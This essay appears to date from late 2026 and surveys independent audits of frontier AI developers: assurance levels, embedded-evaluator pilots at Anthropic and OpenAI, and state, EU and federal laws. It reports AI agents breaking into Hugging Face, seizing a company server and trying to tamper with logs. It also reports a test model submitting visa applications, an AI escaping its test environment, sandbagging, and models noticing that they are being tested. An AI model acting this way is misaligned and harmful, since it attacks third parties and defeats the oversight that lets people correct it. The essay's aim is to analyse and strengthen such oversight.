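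More worryingly, newer models rarely mention the user's identity in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of its written reasoning and GLM-4.6 in 64%, but the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. An evaluator who reads a model's reasoning to check whether it has recognised a test could therefore miss that it has.

Some remedies take little effort. Asking the model to be objective narrowed the gap in grades but didn't close it, while three of four detailed marking guides did. An evaluator could also run the same test under several identities and compare the results. Using only invented names would hide the tester's identity, but Zhong and colleagues warn that such tests may miss how a model treats real people with power.

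In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, said that auditors should sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that having people review random conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and the methods can complement each other. Auditors can use deliberate tests to look for dangers that haven't appeared yet, and samples of ordinary use to check whether the test results were realistic. OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations with a new model combines some advantages of both.

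Steinhardt said of the wider problem, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." METR thinks a traditional test before release can't establish whether a model has learned to evade its developer's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Evaluators would have to examine the company as well as the model, working more like the three assessors OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face break-in.

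## Audits with access to company records and staff

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need the same access as a company's employees, because problems like the Hugging Face break-in can arise long before a model is finished. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders work inside the company, so we can now compare a detailed proposal for audits with the first trials.

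### What an auditor would examine

In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to examine a whole company instead of a single model. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent that pursues the wrong goal and damages a user's property
- theft of models or users' data, or tampering with them
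- social harms, such as addiction to AI or chatbots that make self-harm easier

This list is broader than most safety frameworks. Meta's chatbot rules and the sycophantic GPT-4o update would both have been within scope.

Auditors would look at the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance, including who makes decisions and whether staff cut corners. Hardware matters because records of computing use can reveal a large training run that the company has not disclosed.

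Examining the whole company guards against several ways in which an accurate result can mislead:

- The auditor sees the best-behaved model while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company.
- The company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool after the audit.
- Each part is safe separately, but the parts are dangerous in combination. A model might refuse a harmful request in a chat and still help with it when software breaks the job into many small steps.
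- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the model are not. A thief who copies the model can run it without any safeguards.

The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the first problem. OpenAI monitored most internal use of its coding agents but not its hacking tests. An auditor who examined only the coding agents could truthfully have written a favourable report.

### How an auditor reaches and publishes a finding

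The auditor starts with the company's safety claims and the standards that apply to it, then chooses how to test them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own criteria and to change the scope when they find something unexpected. They also want auditors to have access to the inner workings of models, training processes, computing records, governance records and staff. To protect secrets, only part of the audit team might read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI tool could also summarise documents that are too sensitive to share, though the auditor would have to trust the summary.

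Before publication, the company gets a chance to correct factual errors and may fix the problems the auditor found, but it should not influence the conclusions. The report gives the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Directors and executives receive the full report, and regulators sometimes do too. The public may get a summary or a redacted version.

The report also states the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the conclusions lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, at regular intervals and again after major releases or serious incidents. Automated checks would track settings that change daily. A yearly audit alone would probably have missed Grok's image-editing feature, which caused most of its harm within two weeks of launch.

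### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) tell readers how far to rely on an audit. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust:

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its written reasoning and with filters on or off, plus a few internal documents | The company's statements about how it trained the model and how it makes decisions |
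| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, computing records, safety documents, decision records, past incidents and staff from several departments | That the records are genuine and the samples are representative |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models, detailed logs and any area of concern | That no well-organised deception has escaped the checks |
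| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything needed to understand the company's systems, hardware and governance | Almost nothing |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards, reads what the company provides and interviews a few key people. METR had much of this access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

An AAL-2 auditor checks more of the company's claims. It repeats some of the company's tests to see whether staff ran them as described, and uses statistical signatures to confirm that customers are getting the model it audited. It looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. It also compares the company's policies with release checklists, records of warnings and employees' accounts of what happens in practice. An auditor at either of these levels may find honest mistakes but is less likely to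 detect fraud.

At AAL-3, a lead auditor stays for years, brings in specialists and may investigate anything that looks worrying. Cryptographic records help show that logs are genuine. AAL-4 adds continuous checks meant to catch a company trying to deceive its auditor. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade", which suggests that even rival governments could rely on it.

They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI because the best existing assessments already reach it. They recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and better protection for secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on technology and organisations that don't exist yet.

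The recommendation of AAL-2 therefore reflects both what the risks require and what auditors will soon be able to do. Brundage and colleagues also write that higher levels may be appropriate where mistakes could do serious harm or companies have strong incentives to cut corners. Both conditions apply to companies competing to build models that can break into other people's computers, so by that reasoning they already need more than AAL-2.

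Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the proposal. These organizations now do this kind of auditing and could gain from more of it, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully. But their staff also know from experience how little outsiders usually see. The proposal calls for a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would limit these organizations' freedom too.

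### Checking one claim at AAL-2

Suppose Alder, an invented developer, says that it monitors every test in which a model can reach the internet, and that staff investigate every urgent alert within 30 minutes. At AAL-1, Alder's auditor, Birch, would read a description of the monitoring system, interview the person in charge and try a few examples. Birch would have to accept Alder's own list of tests.

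At AAL-2, Birch can compare that list with the computing records. These show 430 tests with internet access in the past three months, but the monitoring logs cover only 400. The other 30 were hacking tests that a separate team ran on its own machines.

Birch then picks 60 urgent alerts at random. If staff had responded late to 5% of all urgent alerts, a sample of this size would include at least one late response about 95% of the time. Birch finds none. But two of the on-call staff it interviews say they often mark an alert as "investigated" before looking at it, to stop the response timer.

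Birch reports that the claim about monitoring is false, because Alder monitored only 93% of the tests, and that the claim about response times is unproven. Alder then extends its monitoring and changes how it records responses. In its report, Birch confirms these changes and keeps the original findings.

No test of Alder's model would have revealed either problem, and the interviews revealed a fault that did not show in the logs. But if somebody at Alder had deleted embarrassing alerts before Birch arrived, Birch might well not have noticed. The two higher levels are meant to detect that kind of deception.

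### Anthropic lets evaluators in

In a September 2026 essay on pacing AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 18 September, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as a partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which would let evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

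Accenture is an awkward choice of evaluator because it helps businesses and governments adopt AI. That work gives it useful knowledge of how they use the technology, but also a commercial interest in reassuring them. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic will pay for the work itself, though it says pooled or government funding would be better.

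METR has no comparable business helping companies adopt AI. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and holding early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

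Three weeks later METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report raised concerns about how close leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A test of a released product could not have shown this. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

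### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman matched Amodei's offer on 12 September, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later OpenAI published the four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gave the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

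OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI linked them to its White House pledge to work with outside auditors but did not mention Altman's promise. The announced terms were as follows:

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | At first, selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
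| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitoring planned later | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of what it did, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
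| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |

Apollo planned to send six people for four months and publish two reports. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the group accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff who take part.

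Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy than oversight. It will publish some of what it learns, but its reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

The publication rules are better than OpenAI's earlier ones, which required the company's approval for reports on unreleased models. OpenAI also had the final say on what went into its system cards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Under the new agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect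 its conclusions. Transluce controls its own report, subject to redactions, and will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive Transluce's full findings.

However, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was one of those. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another research prototype, it could warn the committee but not the public, or the companies that the prototype might attack.

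The rules on talking to employees are also restrictive. Apollo can publish what it learns in a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. NPR reports that Apollo's assessors must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

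OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also said it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Requiring confirmation is reasonable, because an employee may misremember or know only part of what happened. The approved list is harder to justify. The most useful witnesses to the events of June and July might have been the on-call staff who let the hacking test continue, and a company choosing the list might not think of them. Employees who remember the October dismissals may also not want OpenAI to know they spoke to an outsider.

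Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which he says is voluntary, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, but such access can still be too narrow to show how the whole company works.

### Apollo's complaint

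By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing the terms of their agreement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said OpenAI was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while the two sides were still talking. Faisal (2026) quotes both statements in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

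The disagreement matters because Apollo had set out to examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about doing it, OpenAI would be able to tell.

Access to one part of one model's training could help test the first claim for that model, and perhaps provide some evidence on the fourth. It couldn't show how OpenAI's models behave when staff use them. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment", which is clearly right if Meinke's description is accurate.

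Chen referred to "initial" access, so OpenAI might have provided more later. The original announcement also promised only "selected" models and described the work in stages, so the two sides may have understood the same words differently. But Chen didn't specify in the quoted reply what Apollo will get or when, though four months is not a long wait. An agreement that listed the models, training stages and dates would have prevented much of the dispute.

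In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on decisions. Apollo had also said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It went ahead after securing the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the arrangement. Without that right, the public might have learned about the narrow scope only from a footnote in the final report, or not at all.

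### Can assessors stay independent?

Assessors who work inside a company may gradually accept its idea of what is normal, including which alerts are safe to ignore. They share an office with its staff, depend on them for explanations and may hope to work there one day. The risk grows with longer stays, which the higher assurance levels require. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction between audit and industry jobs, and OpenAI's protocols include waiting periods and rules on conflicts of interest. Auditors could also rotate their staff and have colleagues outside the company review the evidence.

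There is little sign so far of assessors growing too close to the companies that host them. METR and Redwood Research published awkward findings about OpenAI after six days there, and Apollo complained publicly less than three weeks after its pilot was announced. But growing close to a host takes longer than a few weeks, so these cases can't show how assessors would behave after three years.

The company's power to redact is a more immediate problem. Some redactions are necessary, but the company could also remove the evidence that readers need to check a conclusion and call it a trade secret. Allowing assessors to say how redactions affected their conclusions helps, but readers must still trust the assessors. It would be better if someone independent of the company read the full report. OpenAI's committee is a useful reader, but it belongs to the foundation that part-owns the company, whereas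 a regulator would have no such connection.

The company also chooses its assessors and often pays them. An assessor that refuses payment still depends on the company for access. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI but hopes to do a larger assessment with broader access in early 2027. The two sides have not finalised the details, so a harsh report this winter could put that assessment at risk. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. An independent fund that both paid and assigned assessors would go further. In one experiment in India, a similar change made pollution auditors report more truthfully.

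### Skills, secrets and false comfort

Few people can do this work, and one organization, METR, is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. If governments suddenly required deep audits everywhere, companies might hire unqualified firms. This is a good argument against moving too fast, but finding enough auditors is not impossible. A permanent team of six at each of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would require 54 people. A full AAL-2 audit would need more, including experts in security and governance, but they don't all have to be AI researchers, since an ordinary auditor can compare a list of tests with computing records. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms form teams with specialist subcontractors, and that the field set up an accreditation scheme.

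Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk. An assessor could leak a company's secrets, or a spy could steal them from the assessor's laptop. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had research stolen. OpenAI reduces this risk by screening Transluce's staff and having them work on site with OpenAI's equipment. Companies already share confidential information with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. Anthropic gives its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, so showing them to a METR team of six would add at most 3% to the number of readers. An audit could also make a company more secure, for example by finding a poorly protected server.

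Security is a better reason to restrict access to the models than to restrict conversations with staff. Giving assessors access to Slack is difficult because employees also use it for personal and legal matters. The company could let assessors request searches on particular subjects, and it could log any request it refuses.

The hardest problem to solve is that a narrow audit can falsely reassure people. Suppose Apollo examined one part of one model's training and found nothing wrong. Apollo would describe the audit's limits carefully, but a politician or customer might remember only that outside experts had examined OpenAI and found no problems. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that the industry can rely on outside groups like Apollo. A narrow audit could therefore help a company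 avoid a more thorough one.

Assurance levels and expiry conditions help if people who repeat an audit's findings repeat those too. A company could promise to state a report's scope and assurance level whenever it cites the report. Even an audit that covers very little is an improvement if the auditors state exactly what they covered. Waiting for perfect audits would leave the public relying on the company's word, which can also give false comfort.

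### How the first trials score

The trials at Anthropic and OpenAI do better on access than on the other features of independence:

| Feature | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI, with Apollo and Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays | Weak. Anthropic chooses its assessors and pays at least one of the others | Weak. OpenAI chooses the assessors, though Transluce accepts no payment |
| What the assessor may see | Strong as announced. Employee-like access | Mixed. More than ordinary testers see, but Apollo disputes how much |
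| Who sets the scope | Unsettled. Anthropic said in September that it was still working out many details of embedded evaluation | Weak to mixed. Assessors choose some methods, but OpenAI decides on extra access |
| Who controls publication | Mixed. METR publishes, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Mixed. Assessors can explain the limits, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
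| Whether it can stop a release | No | No, though a committee with that power receives Transluce's full findings |

METR's work at Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-2, because METR's staff have broad access to the company over time. Apollo's pilot is long enough for that level but would be far too narrow, because it covers only one part of one model's training. Transluce's six weeks fit AAL-1 better, even though Transluce will see some of the safety documents that an AAL-2 auditor would use.

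To question the hacking tests in June, an assessor at OpenAI would have needed to see the security alerts and speak to the staff who handled them. Under the current terms, OpenAI would decide whether to allow this access, and it could also end the voluntary programme.

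## Laws and pledges: who must accept review and who can stop a release

Unlike a voluntary programme, which a company can end when the findings become awkward, a law is binding. By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier models, and six companies had signed a safety pledge at the White House. Most of these rules leave developers to review their own models and report what they find. Only the EU's rules let an outside authority take a model off the market.

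### The rules in December 2026

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Signed September 2026 |
| Who reviews | The developer, usually an outside evaluator, and the EU's AI Office if it chooses | The developer | The developer | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee |
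| When | Before release, then as risks change | Before or at release | Before or at release | During training and deployment |
| Outsiders' access | The AI Office can demand documents and access to the model | None required | None required | Not specified |
| What the public gets | A summary, where necessary | The safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same as in California | Nothing required |
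| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None |
| Who can stop a release | The European Commission | Only the developer | Only the developer | Only the developer |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

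The EU's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The code of practice explains how a developer can meet those duties. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show the Commission that it complies. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

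Under the code, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The developer can also proceed without them if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. These exceptions leave scarce experts free to test for new dangers, but the developer decides whether they apply. The AI Office normally receives the full report on the model only around launch.

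The European Commission doesn't approve models in advance, so a dangerous model could be on sale for weeks before the Commission acted. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects some whistleblowers and sets duties that mostly apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the new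 version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's legislature went further in 2025, passing a RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in exchange for amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the RAISE Act, unlike most such rules, has no whistleblower protections.

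Illinois became the first state to require an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor each year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). The companies must publish redacted reports, the Illinois Senate Democrats say. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, so a company that follows a weak framework might pass.

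No federal statute overrides these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules. President Trump later ordered the Justice Department to challenge some state laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

### What the companies promised at the White House

OpenAI's president and the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should monitor what their models can do and how they behave, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this.

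The accord itself had no deadlines. The companies agreed some with the administration in early December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee.

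The accord sets no date by which auditors must finish. It also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a consultancy to audit controls that the consultancy had helped design.

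The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is also working on a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders warned in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end in mid-February. According to a White House account, it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

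### The Grok images and other harms below the threshold

SB 53 took effect three days after X launched Grok's image-editing feature, but an earlier start would have made little difference. Under the California law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and it must arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision or escaping its developer's control. These do not include undressing people in photographs. New York's amended law has the same limitation, and nothing in the accord would clearly lead an auditor to examine an image editor.

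The words "single incident" also exclude harm spread across many incidents. If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to harm themselves in separate conversations, each conversation would be its own incident, and none would come near the threshold. The flattering GPT-4o update and Meta's chatbot rules therefore fall outside these laws, however many people they affected.

The EU's code requires every signatory to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It lists child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images only among further examples to consider. xAI could have argued that the danger didn't come from Grok's advanced capabilities, since much weaker models also edit photographs. The Digital Services Act, which requires X to assess the risks of its own network, was better suited to the problem.

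There is a reasonable case for keeping frontier laws narrow, because expert testers are scarce and no lawsuit could undo a catastrophe. Other laws already cover many smaller harms. The states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection law, and since May 2026 the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. But these laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt, and a victim may not know a picture exists until thousands of people have seen it.

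The EU has closed part of the gap by amending its AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI tools that make child abuse material and "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers both apps built for these purposes and general-purpose tools that lack reasonable safeguards, even if most people use those tools innocently. Fines for banned practices can reach 7% of worldwide sales or €35 million, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

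The ban's main advantage is that regulators can enforce it by trying the tool and seeing whether it undresses people. Under the Digital Services Act, they have to argue about whether X assessed a risk properly and whether Grok belonged in the assessment. However, the ban doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the tool before launch, and it took effect 11 months after the Grok feature appeared. A ban also covers only harms that legislators already know about. This one would not have stopped a chatbot from flirting with children.

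### An agent attack during internal use

These rules suit an incident like the Hugging Face break-in somewhat better. Under the EU's code, a developer must send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, although lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers research. OpenAI told the public one day after it discovered its role, so the deadline would not have made it act faster. A report in late June or early July, before the agents attacked anyone else, would have been more useful.

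California's law would probably not have required that report. It treats loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents injured nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this substantially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The agents tried to tamper with logs during a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued either way about whether the law covered this. The company might have mentioned the problem in its next summary of internal risks, but that could have come weeks after the attack.

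The accord addresses this danger more directly than the state laws do. Companies promise to ensure that, in both training and deployment, their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. An auditor who took that promise seriously would have asked how OpenAI monitored its hacking tests and found that it didn't monitor them. But OpenAI could have chosen an auditor who asked about something else, and no rule would have made it publish or act on the auditor's findings.

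### Bills in Congress

On the day of the White House signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can stop. Warner's office said that Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The objection blocked quick passage but was not a vote on the bill's merits.

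Warner had proposed a Secure AI Act in July. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the bill would require developers to give government testers access to their most capable models, but developers wouldn't need the government's approval before release. The director of the National Security Agency would share advice, which companies could ignore.

The FRONTIER Act is a different bill, introduced in the House in July by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Erin Houchin, one of its Republican sponsors, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that week as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it in September as pending before a House committee. It divides developers into three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one before:

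| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Publish a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor to check compliance with it, and send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
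| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge continuously whether the company's precautions are adequate |

The verifier's work goes well beyond the pilots at OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the company must give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and the review covers internal use. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company can't soften the findings first. The company has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the plan is good enough. The public gets a redacted version of the report, and officials can have redactions reviewed if they seem too broad. Violations can cost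 up to $1 million a day.

If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. President Trump's June order did not explicitly give the US government this power, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

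FRONTIER might have helped in July. Unlike California's law, it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's staff knew by 5 July that agents had taken over a company server. If this counted as loss of control, the company would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that a problem on its own servers didn't qualify. The emergency power probably wouldn't have applied, because the damage to Hugging Face was far below the threshold for a catastrophe. A verifier with access to the security alerts might still have persuaded OpenAI to keep the tests switched off.

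Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out two gaps that would be easy to fix. A research company that spent $20 billion but had no revenue would escape the top tier, because a developer has to meet both conditions. Officials could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained very efficiently might escape the rules altogether.

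Other weaknesses are more fundamental. The company still chooses its verifier. The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard so broad that two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Verifiers are also immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct. Without that protection, nobody may be willing to do the job, but it leaves fear of losing their licence as verifiers' main reason to be careful.

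FRONTIER is also narrower than an earlier draft, which would have overridden some state laws for three years, as Roll Call (2026) reported. More than 200 state legislators objected to that draft. King says the new version would override new state rules on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the earlier draft "net-negative as written" and FRONTIER "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

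In the Senate, Cruz has been working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican leader John Thune on a bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Semafor described it as the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

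### Two proposals from inside the industry

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The proposal is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing the idea by September. Elon Musk suggested instead that companies, including leading Chinese ones, test each other's models.

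A standards body could update its tests quickly and hire experts who would not accept a civil servant's salary. Rivals also have the skill to test each other's models and a strong motive to find faults, though an equally strong one to exaggerate them. But an AI company could leave a voluntary body that threatened to fail its new model. The body that regulates American brokers can discipline them because the law requires most of them to join it.

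Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for legislation in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

This plan would restrict internal use more than FRONTIER, which has no waiting period. The wait would let evaluators examine a model before the company used it to speed up its research, whereas a test just before public launch might come too late. However, the wait would burden the leading companies much more than an audit that ran alongside their normal work.

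### The case against mandatory review

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the companies it is meant to control, often through rules that keep newcomers out. The suspicion is understandable when the largest developers are asking for regulation. OpenAI has endorsed FRONTIER, and Anthropic could more easily afford the reviews Amodei wants than a start-up could.

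The thresholds partly address this objection, since FRONTIER would impose its most expensive duties on the largest companies and leave most of the AI industry alone. But capture could also happen through the verifiers, since developers would choose them. King sees competition between verifiers as an advantage because developers will avoid slow or incompetent ones, but they may avoid demanding ones too.

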